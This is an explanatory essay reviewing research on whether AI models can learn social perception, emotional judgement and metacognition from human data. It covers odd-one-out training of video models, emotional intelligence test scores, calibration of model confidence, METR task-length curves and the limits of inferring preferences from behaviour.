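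Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, and clearer instructions or more annotators would reduce it. Some arises because annotators see a single frame or comment without what came before. A photograph of a scowl may not contain enough information to tell anger from concentration. People can also feel two things at once, and different annotators may pick different ones.

Annotators can also agree and be wrong. The GoEmotions annotators, who labeled Reddit comments, were all English speakers from India, while most Reddit users live elsewhere, so they could all misread the same joke. If six out of ten people label a face "angry" and four label it "concentrating", a majority vote records it as angry. The split may describe the face better, because a model can learn from it that anyone who sees only this photograph should be unsure.

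## Can a machine learn social and emotional judgement from human data?

Language models given only a written description of a short clip of people together often predict viewers' judgements of it better than vision models given the clip itself. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on 250 three-second clips of everyday actions. At least ten people rated each clip for features such as whether the people in it were facing each other or acting together, and how pleasant and intense the scene was. Other people described each clip in a sentence.

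A vision model turns a clip into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and a language model does the same with a sentence. Garcia and colleagues used 200 of the clips to work out how to predict each rating from these numbers, then tested the predictions on the other 50. These are the correlations with people's ratings for the image model and the language model that did best overall:

| What people rated | Image model, given the clip | Language model, given descriptions |
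|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Whether people face each other | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Whether they are communicating | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Whether they are acting together | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| How pleasant the scene is | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How intense it is | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The image model was good at layout but poor at telling whether two people were doing something together. For every social rating, the best single model was a language model, although the researchers tested 348 image models and only about two dozen language models.

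The comparison gives the language models an advantage, because they worked from descriptions by people who had watched the clips. Someone who writes that two friends are arguing has already made the social judgement. Shuffling the words in the descriptions made little difference to most ratings, so the results depended mainly on which words people had chosen. The vision models had to extract the same information from the images, and mostly failed.

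Part of what vision models miss in social scenes may be how bodies are arranged in space. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) suggests that people rely on cues such as gaze direction and physical contact, which most vision models don't capture. Developers usually train these models to recognise objects or name actions, so a model can learn to tell dancing from cooking without learning to detect whether the dancers like each other.

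### Choosing the odd one out

People can compare social scenes even when they can't say what they see in them. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, showed 245 people three clips at a time and asked them to pick the odd one out, based on what the people in the clips were doing. They collected 49,484 choices about 250 clips. The participants didn't have to name an emotion, which annotators often disagree about, or say which clip was better, as they would in a preference comparison.

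Each choice implies that the other two clips belong together. Garcia and Isik used the choices to adjust vision models so that clips people kept together got similar embeddings. They measured the distance *d* between two embeddings on a scale from 0, when they point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. If someone left clips A and B together and rejected C, the triplet loss is

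triplet loss = max(0, *d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C) + 0.2)

Suppose A shows a hug, B shows someone comforting a friend and C shows two people wrestling. An untrained model might place the hug closer to the wrestling, because both show people with their arms around each other. If *d*(A, B) is 0.5 and *d*(A, C) is 0.4, the loss is 0.3, and training changes the model to reduce it. Once the distances are 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the loss is zero and this choice has no further effect. Because of the 0.2 in the formula, the loss is zero only when the odd clip, C, is at least 0.2 farther from A than B is.

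The triplet loss deals with three clips at a time, so Garcia and Isik added a second loss for the overall pattern. For each pair of clips, they calculated how often people had kept the two together when both appeared in the same trio. This gave them a similarity matrix, a table with an entry for every pair. Six times in each pass through the data, the training program took 24 clips, which form 276 pairs, and calculated

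matrix loss = −correlation(model's distances, human distances)

The two losses together worked slightly better than either alone. Training changed less than 2% of each model's adjustable numbers. For one model, it took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

Garcia and Isik then tested the models on 50 clips left out of training. They report *R*², here the square of the rank correlation between each model's similarities and people's. They also measured how often each model picked the same odd one out as a person; a random guess would match a third of the time.

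| Model | *R*² before | *R*² after | Same choice before | Same choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 | 60% | 72% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (smaller version) | 0.058 | 0.165 | 64% | 71% |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 | 64% | 74% |
| CLIP | 0.127 | 0.156 | 69% | 68% |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 | 67% | 65% |

The best language model, working from captions, had an *R*² of 0.134 and matched people's odd-one-out choices 70% of the time. Four of the five trained vision models had a higher *R*², but only three matched people's choices more often. CLIP and VideoMAE became slightly worse at picking the odd one out after training, though with only 368 test choices, a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

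### Did the model just learn the captions?

Garcia and Isik tested whether the human choices had taught the vision models anything beyond what captions contain. They trained V-JEPA 2.1 again in the same way, but with choices calculated from the language model's caption embeddings instead of human choices. This version reached an *R*² of 0.123, compared with 0.165 for the one trained on human choices.

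The low score is unsurprising, because a model that learns from captions is unlikely to do much better than the captions themselves. But after training on human choices, the model accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's judgements that the captions did not, up from 2%. This small extra part may be tacit knowledge or detail that didn't fit in a one-sentence caption. Longer descriptions would help to tell which.

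Garcia and Isik also tested whether the training carried over to other tasks. It made pleasantness, intensity and the balance of power between two people easier to read from the model's embeddings, although the model had not been given labels for these. It made it slightly harder to read whether people were communicating. The model recognised ordinary actions no worse than before.

The most demanding test used cartoons of simple shapes, without faces or bodies, helping, chasing or blocking one another in two dimensions. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier to sort 400 cartoons into friendly, neutral and hostile from the model's embeddings. On 100 new cartoons, accuracy was 81%, up from 55% before the odd-one-out training, while agreement among people was about 83%. The classifier learned from labelled cartoons, although Garcia and Isik call this "zero-shot"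 transfer. Still, a model that had only learned to match faces or settings would have gained little on this test from the odd-one-out training.

### A ceiling of 0.213

The noise ceiling in this experiment was an *R*² of 0.213, which seems very low for a task that people find easy. Garcia and Isik estimated it by repeatedly splitting the judgements of each pair of clips into two random halves and measuring how well the halves agreed. After they corrected for halving the data, the correlation was about 0.46, which they squared to get the ceiling.

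The figure may be low because the data are sparse and noisy, rather than because people see social scenes very differently. The 368 test choices covered 637 of the 1,225 possible pairs, and each choice involves three pairs, so there were fewer than two judgements per pair on average. A pair that two people judged can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. The third clip in each choice also adds noise, because a hug and a dance look alike next to a fight but not next to another hug. More judgements of each pair would probably have raised the ceiling considerably.

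The best model reached 81% of this ceiling, which is roughly what a second, equally sparse set of human judgements would score. A model that had learned the average opinion perfectly could do better, because it would add no noise of its own. By the standard theory of test reliability, it could reach an *R*² of about 0.46. The best model reached 37% of that, so it had more left to learn than the 81% suggests.

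Sparse data also make it hard to tell whether the model outperformed the captions. Training clearly helped V-JEPA 2.1, raising its 95% confidence interval from 0.016–0.080 to 0.109–0.216. But the interval after training includes the captions' 0.134, so the model's lead over them could be due to chance.

The 245 judges were also a narrow group, recruited through an American university's research platform and with an average age of 19.5. Their choices may reflect how young Americans compare three-second scenes, and a model trained on them could apply the same judgements in places where a gesture or the distance between two people means something else.

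### The same method with pictures of objects

For still pictures, it is easier to check whether learning from human similarity judgements improves a model on tasks that have right answers. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues started from people's odd-one-out choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. They noticed that vision models group pictures well by fine categories, such as dog breeds, but badly by broad ones. One model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background.

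There were too few human choices to retrain large models directly, so the researchers used them to adjust one model, the teacher, until it agreed with people's choices 61.7% of the time. The noise ceiling, which is the highest agreement possible given that people differ in their choices, was 66.7%. The teacher then made odd-one-out choices about a much larger collection of photographs, and other models learned from those choices. After this training, the models placed the lizards near other animals.

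The researchers tested the trained models on new choices by 473 people. In comparisons between broad categories, the models agreed with people 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% afterwards. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. A model that has learned the majority view will match it more often than a person with their own opinions, so the higher score does not make the models better judges than people.

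After training, the models also tended to be more uncertain about choices that people took longer to make. On the broad comparisons, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Nobody had told the models which choices were difficult, but the teacher had learned from both people's choices and estimates of how uncertain those choices were.

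The training also made the models better at recognising things. With only one labelled example of each category to learn from, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. On a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable. With photographs, a developer can spot such a flaw when the model calls a lizard a plant, but there is rarely a similar check for social scenes.

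### Rating a film moment by moment

A three-second clip can show a hug but not why it happened. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies*, used three longer animated films or excerpts, each lasting between three and ten minutes. Viewers gave continuous ratings with a joystick as they watched. One group rated how positive or negative the emotional tone was, and another rated how strongly the characters' mental states came across. The researchers left out the least consistent fifth of the raters and averaged the ratings from the rest.

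Three language models that can process images, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaDA-V, rated the same films one frame at a time. On average, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.43 for emotional tone and 0.27 for mental states. The results varied a lot between films. In the excerpt from *Despicable Me*, Qwen3-VL's ratings of emotional tone correlated with people's at 0.66, while Gemma 3's ratings of mental states correlated at −0.05.

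These figures are slightly too high because Huang and colleagues shifted the human ratings by whatever delay gave the best match, to allow for the time people take to move a joystick. This typically raised a correlation by about 0.03, and never by more than 0.09.

The models were seriously limited by getting frames without sound. They missed the dialogue, which probably matters more for working out what characters think than for telling whether a scene is sad. They were also small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models might do better. Adding written descriptions of the preceding seconds often helped Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, especially with emotional tone. But in one film, a little context seems to have led Gemma 3 to read strong thoughts and feelings into early frames where people saw hardly any.

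The models agreed more with one another than with people. A developer who labels data with several models and keeps the labels they agree on could therefore keep errors that the models share. Agreement between models is even weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between people, because the models may have learned from largely the same pictures and text.

### Better than people on paper

Language models have scored much higher than people on written tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first developed them. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational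 judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) had already reported that models could beat people on a similar test.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most effective response to an emotional situation | 78% | 52% |
| Naming the emotion a situation would cause | 78% | 60% |
| Naming a blend of two emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Managing one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
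| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

In one question, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's meeting. The options include cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him and listening until he calms down a little.

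Some of the models may have been trained on the questions, because the full text of several tests is available online. That is less likely to explain their highest average score, which was on the test of managing one's own emotions. Its questions are under copyright, and Schlegel and colleagues could not reprint them.

The scoring may also have favoured the models. Experts chose the right answers for one test, and most of the other answers came from psychological theories. For the crying colleague, the right answer comes from a theory of conflict management about when to accommodate, compromise, collaborate, compete or avoid. A model trained on a lot of writing about psychology has an advantage here. People who choose a different answer may be less skilled, or they may disagree with the theory.

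ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests. Across 467 people, the average score was 62% on the original questions and 63% on the new ones, but some tests differed widely in difficulty between the two versions. People averaged 69% on one original test and 93% on ChatGPT's version. On another test, they averaged 68% on the original and 47% on the new version. People who did well on an original also tended to do well on the new version, with a correlation of 0.46. The model had therefore learned enough to write plausible questions, but not enough to control their difficulty.

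### When someone else has done the looking

A written question leaves out much of the work of a real social judgement, because its writer has already decided what matters and put it into words. A question might say that a woman's colleagues are unfriendly, whereas in an office she would have to work that out from short answers, glances and a lack of invitations. The language models in Garcia's experiment had the same advantage, because a person had watched each clip and described it. The Geneva emotional competence test, which supplied the two workplace tests in the table, also includes a part on recognising emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues did not use it.

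Multiple-choice questions also narrow the problem by listing five emotions, one of which is correct. Someone who meets Alfonso after his supervisor has left has no such list. They have to notice that there is something to ask about, and may have to decide whether to mention it.

Adding a picture does not always solve this. For *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues wrote 5,095 questions, with help from GPT-4.1, about photographs of rituals, gatherings and other social scenes from many cultures. The best of ten models answered 93.88% correctly, but the researchers suspect that models preferred the most positive description regardless of the photograph. People at a ceremony are usually respectful or happy, so a model could score well this way while barely using the image. The models did worst on questions about false beliefs,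 where someone in the picture believes something untrue, scoring between 19% and 83%.

Schlegel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that software now recognises emotions from video, sound and text as accurately as people do. However, the answers counted as correct in such tests may only be the labels that most annotators chose.

One overall score for emotional intelligence can mislead. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point in the title of their paper, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*. People tend to develop these abilities together because they learn about feelings partly by watching faces and getting things wrong. A model can learn what people write about relief without learning to spot it on someone's face, so a high score on a written test is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than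 in a person.

### Learning from the best customer-service agents

In written conversation, the model has access to the same words as the person it learns from. In the 2023 working paper *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents who helped small businesses with software problems by text chat. The agents' employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

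The developers had trained the assistant on past conversations, along with each one's outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant could therefore learn which replies tended to go with a quick solution and a satisfied customer, without the best agents having to explain how they calmed an angry customer or worked out what was wrong from a vague complaint.

Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled gained almost nothing. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Customers' messages also became more positive.

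There is some evidence that the assistant spread the best agents' habits, rather than just saving everyone typing. Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it for a while still worked faster than they had before they started using it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions.

The employer did not choose at random who got the assistant first, so the comparison is reliable only if the performance of agents with and without it had been changing in similar ways beforehand. The results also do not show how much of the gain came from better social skills. An agent who knows how to fix a payroll error can solve the problem quickly and please the customer without being especially good at reading moods.

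The assistant had two advantages that most of the models in this section lacked. The text contained nearly everything that passed between agent and customer, because they could not see or hear each other. The company also recorded whether each problem was solved, so the developers could favour replies that worked over replies that only sounded kind. The best agents had little to learn from the assistant, because much of its skill came from their own conversations. The version of the study published in a journal in 2025 reported that the quality of their work fell slightly.

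## Can a machine learn from people to judge its own competence?

Customer-support agents have to notice when they do not know an answer, then look it up or pass the customer to a colleague. An AI assistant that cannot do the same will give wrong answers as readily as right ones.

Psychologists divide this ability, metacognition, into monitoring and control. Monitoring means judging how one's own thinking is going. It includes confidence in an answer, the feeling of knowing a name that won't come to mind, and noticing a mistake. Control means acting on that judgement, for example by checking the answer, switching to another method or asking for help. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) gives the example of a student revising for an exam, who may put down the books and go out with friends because they wrongly believe they know the material.

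### Ten answers

Imagine that someone answers ten questions and says how confident they are in each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| 60% | 5 | 2 (40%) |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of right answers. This person is too confident by 10 percentage points in the top row and 20 in the bottom row, an average of 15.

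Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One way to measure it is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one got higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. The 6 right and 4 wrong answers here make 24 pairs. The right answer got higher confidence in 12 of them, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the score is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average.

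Someone else might get the same six answers right and say "60%" every time. Their calibration would be perfect, but their sensitivity would be 0.5, and nobody could use their confidence to decide which answers to check. The person in the table could become perfectly calibrated by saying 80% instead of 90% and 40% instead of 60%, but their sensitivity would still be 0.71. A developer can correct a model's overconfidence in a similar way, but that will not help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

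Sensitivity scores like this one also depend on how good someone is at the task. Psychologists often try to remove that influence by working out how well a person would have to perform to produce their pattern of confidence, then dividing that by how well they actually performed. A ratio of 1 means their confidence reflected all the information behind their answers.

### Where a feeling of confidence comes from

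People rarely know what produced the confidence they state. Fleming describes confidence as an inference from cues, some of them misleading. For example, when people can't recall something, those who can remember related facts are more confident that they would recognise it.

Speed is another cue. According to *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, an answer that comes to mind quickly and easily tends to feel right, and people are usually less confident when they take longer to respond. Speed is often a useful cue because people answer easy questions faster, but ease can mislead. In the eye-tracking study *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, people who glanced at a picture fewer times than when they first studied it felt more strongly that they knew the answer, whether or not they then chose the right one.

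Even movements can affect confidence. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) used magnetic pulses to stimulate a brain area that prepares movements while people made visual judgements. Stimulating the part linked to the response a person had not chosen made them less confident in correct answers, but no less accurate. Few people would think to mention a movement they hadn't made when explaining their doubts.

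### Why doubt is hard to learn from text

People do much of their self-monitoring privately. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) includes metacognition among the abilities that models lack because human data seldom show them. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts and when its author decided to check a step. On a forum, people who don't know the answer usually post nothing. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on large language models (LLMs), likewise lists training data with few failures or doubts as a possible cause of overconfidence.

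More examples of human doubt would only partly help, because each doubt reflects the writer's own knowledge. A historian might write "I'm not sure of this date" about a date that appears in hundreds of the model's training documents. A model could learn from such remarks how people express doubt and which questions they find hard, but not which of its own answers are wrong.

Control can fail even when a model has the means to check its work. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote competent code for the board but often set up invalid positions. In longer sessions, the programming agent Claude Code kept repeating the mistake despite feedback, even though it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. The researchers expected later models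 to avoid this particular mistake.

### The argument from task length

Mineault and colleagues also see signs of missing metacognition in how AI systems handle long tasks. Their data come mainly from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, mostly on software tasks, and measures a task's length by estimating how long skilled people take to do it. METR reports the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, *t*50, and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, *t*80.

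In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might run the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. This would happen if a task were a chain of *n* equally hard steps, each with probability *p* of success, so that the agent completed the whole task with probability *pⁿ*. Then *t*80/*t*50 would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32.

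For leading models from GPT-4 onwards, Mineault and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.2. For people, they give 0.04. They describe the chance of success on a task of length *t* with the curve

*S*(*t*) = 0.8^((*t*/*t*80)^*k*)

When *t* equals *t*80, this gives 80% whatever the value of *k*. Setting *S*(*t*50) to 0.5 gives *k* = ln 0.32 / ln(*t*80/*t*50). If *k* is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if *k* is lower, the risk seems to fall as the task goes on. The last column below applies the formula to a task ten times as long as *t*80:

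| | *t*80/*t*50 | *k* | Success at ten times *t*80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.32 | 1 | 11% |
| Recent models | 0.19 | 0.68 | 34% |
| People | 0.04 | 0.36 | 60% |

Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do better on long tasks partly because they notice their mistakes and recover from them. They also mention learning during the task and sudden insight. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, *t*50 rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio barely changed. The researchers conclude that models now make fewer errors at each step but still get through long tasks in the same way.

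The comparison looks less favourable to people if people and models have the same *t*50 instead of the same *t*80. With a *t*50 of one hour, *t*80 would be 19 minutes at constant risk, 11 minutes for a recent model and about two and a half minutes for a person. Ord abandons the constant-risk hypothesis in the February 2026 essay *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and points out that a lower *k* is not clearly better, because it helps on very long tasks but hurts on short ones.

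The human figure is also uncertain because it rests on two points, a success rate of 50% on tasks that take about 90 minutes and about 20% on tasks that take 16 hours. The curve through these points implies that skilled professionals fail a fifth of tasks that take about four minutes, which nobody measured directly. In a post published by METR (2026), one of its researchers says that the people attempting its tasks often failed for irrelevant reasons. Such failures are weak evidence of how well people recover from mistakes.

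### Other explanations for the curve

Risk can also appear to fall when some tasks are harder than others. Say that half the tasks of every length carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a 10% risk. The average risk starts at 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, most of the attempts still going are on the easier tasks, and the average has fallen to about 1.5%, although no task has become safer and nobody has corrected a mistake.

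*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot rule this out. Under a standard model of such differences, a measured *k* of 0.68 implies only that the true *k* within a task is at least 0.68. The true *k* could be above 1, in which case the risk would rise as the agent works.

Repeated attempts can help, because an agent that fails mainly on hard tasks will tend to fail the same ones each time. Zhao used METR's repeated runs in this way and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls. For several leading models, the results suggested that it rises. But this analysis assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task.

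That assumption can fail. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Real software tasks may differ from arithmetic, but if longer ones are also harder from the start, we can't learn much from the curve about whether agents recover from errors.

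The ratio of 0.2 is uncertain. METR fits a single curve to each model's results and acknowledges that the 80% figure is therefore not fully independent of the 50% figure. The ratio also varies between models, and the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives figures equivalent to 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.14 for Grok 4. Zhao cites an analysis in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed *t*80 about tenfold.

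The task-length data are therefore only weak evidence of missing metacognition. A more direct test would record how often an agent makes mistakes and how often it notices and corrects them, because an agent that recovers from its errors can have the same success rate as one that makes few.

### Do models know what they know?

Language models can judge their own answers to some extent. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions and could learn to predict whether they knew an answer. But models that put their confidence into words are mostly overconfident, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

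Learning from people can make a machine worse at judging its own competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that training GPT-4 on human feedback worsened the calibration of its answer probabilities, possibly because the reward models used in this training tend to favour confident answers.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that the probabilities a model assigns to possible words track its accuracy better than the confidence it states. The scale used to state confidence may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models rating their confidence from 0 to 100 gave one of just three values more than 75% of the time, while a scale from 0 to 20 worked better.

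*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against self-knowledge. The researchers asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve problems from six collections, then compared the answers with the models' actual results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. After adjusting for overall ability, a model that said it could solve a problem was hardly more likely to do better on it than a model that said it could not.

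A model could produce this pattern by learning which questions are hard in general, perhaps from human writing, without learning what it can do itself. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because some models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. Trying the problem is a sensible way to find out, but Moran and Whiting did not count it as self-knowledge. They also asked only for a yes or no, which may hide finer differences in confidence.

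Other experiments have found that models have a limited ability to introspect. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that models can predict their own behaviour better than another model can. This need not contradict Moran and Whiting, because a model may be able to predict its answer without being able to judge whether the answer is right. In experiments covered by Liu and colleagues, researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it detected anything. Models sometimes detected the pattern, but not reliably.

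Knowing when to abstain is more useful in practice, and the results on this are mixed. The MetaMedQA test includes medical questions about invented conditions and questions with no valid answer. Liu and colleagues list it among the studies in which models failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge, though other studies have had better results. They also report that models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but often don't act on such information. In one comparison, people adjusted their confidence after seeing how well they had done, while models struggled to.

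### Training confidence on right and wrong answers

A developer who can check answers automatically doesn't need people to supply the right level of confidence. The model answers a question and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and a program then sets *y* to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One suitable penalty is the Brier score:

penalty = (*c* − *y*)²

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is

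(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so exaggerating never lowers the average penalty. The second part is small when *p* is near 0 or 1, which rewards a model for separating answers that are almost certainly right from those that are almost certainly wrong. In the ten-answer example, the overconfident person has an average penalty of 0.225. Saying "60%" every time gives 0.24, and saying 80% and 40% gives 0.20, the lowest of the three.

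The same idea applies to abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model should always guess, because "I don't know" always scores 0. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, the model should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Fine-tuning of this general kind can improve both calibration and sensitivity, according to Steyvers and Peters. A version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to state its confidence on trivia questions had a sensitivity of 0.83, on the same scale as the 0.71 in the example. But the gains in sensitivity carried over only partly to other subjects. People seem to have more trouble improving. Training has mostly helped their calibration, and Steyvers and Peters found no evidence that it improves their sensitivity. Copying people might therefore limit how much a model improves.

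Liu and colleagues report that rewarding models for accurate self-assessment also helped them express doubt that matched their internal uncertainty. This match is different from calibration, because a model can be very confident in something false and express that confidence faithfully.

Control is harder to train, because the model has to decide whether more checking is worth the time. Liu and colleagues say that models are poor at dividing limited effort between problems and at judging when to give up on one. Examples from people may be more useful for training control than for training confidence. For example, a programmer's habit of testing code before building on it can help a model even if the two know quite different things.

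Automatic checking also has limits. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it may take years to find out whether a business plan was sound. Developers can often check social judgements only against other people's opinions, so a model would learn how likely people are to agree with its answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

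## What do recorded behaviour and explanations leave out?

Suppose a developer has recorded a careful driver for hundreds of hours on straight roads in clear weather, always at about 20 m/s (72 km/h). At that speed the car needs about 45 metres to stop, because it travels 20 metres while the driver takes a second to react and another 25 metres while braking at 8 m/s². Two rules would reproduce the driver's braking. Under the obstacle rule, the driver brakes on seeing an obstacle less than 45 metres ahead. Under the clear-road rule, the driver brakes when the stretch of road that looks clear is shorter than 45 metres. If the driver can always see at least 150 metres, only an obstacle can make the clear stretch that short, so the driver would brake at the same moments under either rule.

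Now fog cuts visibility to 30 metres. A car following the clear-road rule slows to about 15 m/s so that it can stop within 30 metres. A car following the obstacle rule stays at 20 m/s because it detects no obstacle. If a stationary lorry appears 30 metres ahead, the car covers 20 metres before it starts braking and hits the lorry at more than 55 km/h.

Call the mental process *X* (here, the rule the driver follows) and the recorded behaviour *Y*. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the driver follows one rule rather than the other:

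odds after recording = odds before × P(*Y* | obstacle rule) / P(*Y* | clear-road rule)

In clear weather both rules predict the same behaviour, so the fraction is 1 and the odds never change, however many hours the developer records. Recordings in fog would show which rule the driver follows, and so would asking the driver, since most people know that they slow down in fog. But a developer cannot record every condition in advance, and a driver cannot say whether they brake when looming reaches a threshold or when enough evidence has built up. In such cases the developer needs *Z*, some further trace of the process, such as where the driver was looking.

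### Goals and mistakes

More recordings can reveal which braking rule a driver follows, but no amount of recorded behaviour can separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The result matters to developers who want a machine to do what a driver was trying to do without copying the driver's errors.

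They describe a person with a reward function *R*, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour π:

*p*(*R*) = π

The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. Any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because there is a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

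A driver who follows other cars too closely and sometimes hits one may want to avoid crashes but misjudge distances. The driver might also want to drive exactly this way, crashes included, and do it perfectly. They might want nothing and drive this way automatically, or they might want to crash and be very bad at it. All four explanations predict the same driving in all conditions. A machine that acts on the wrong one could harm the driver. Whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, some goal that fits the person's behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

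Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation already contains the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function gives π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. "The driver wants to do exactly this" adds only a few lines to that description, so it is almost as simple as an explanation can be.

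The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each of the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to include that difference. We also can't distinguish the true goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation, because putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer.

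The proof depends on the programming language being "reasonable", a term nobody has defined precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture, using informal arguments, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones.

A more practical objection is that people work out each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Nobody watching the tailgater would conclude that they were trying to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. When judging driving, people rely mostly on the assumption that drivers do not want to crash.

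Programs that infer goals from behaviour often assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Such a program would mistake a driver's habit of following too closely for a desire to be close to other cars. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more promising method, which starts from this assumption and then adjusts its model of how a person chooses actions to fit that person's systematic mistakes.

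Asking people what they want helps only if they know and are willing to say, which is another assumption. That assumption is safe for a driver who says they did not mean to crash, but less safe for a colleague who says in a flat voice that he doesn't mind swapping shifts. A developer who only wants to predict or copy people can ignore this problem, since the explanations all predict the same behaviour, but a car that copies drivers who follow too closely will also follow too closely.

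### Cognitive dark matter

Most training data for AI consists of behaviour, in the form of text, images and other things people have produced. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and colleagues argue that this is why AI systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some easy ones. On their account, models do well where data and tests are plentiful. They do badly at abilities that strongly affect what people do but leave little trace in the data, because people use them in private, in unrecorded conversations or, as with a sudden insight, only once.

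Their list consists of metacognition, cognitive flexibility (changing approach when circumstances change), lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (thinking of a new explanation for what one has seen), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

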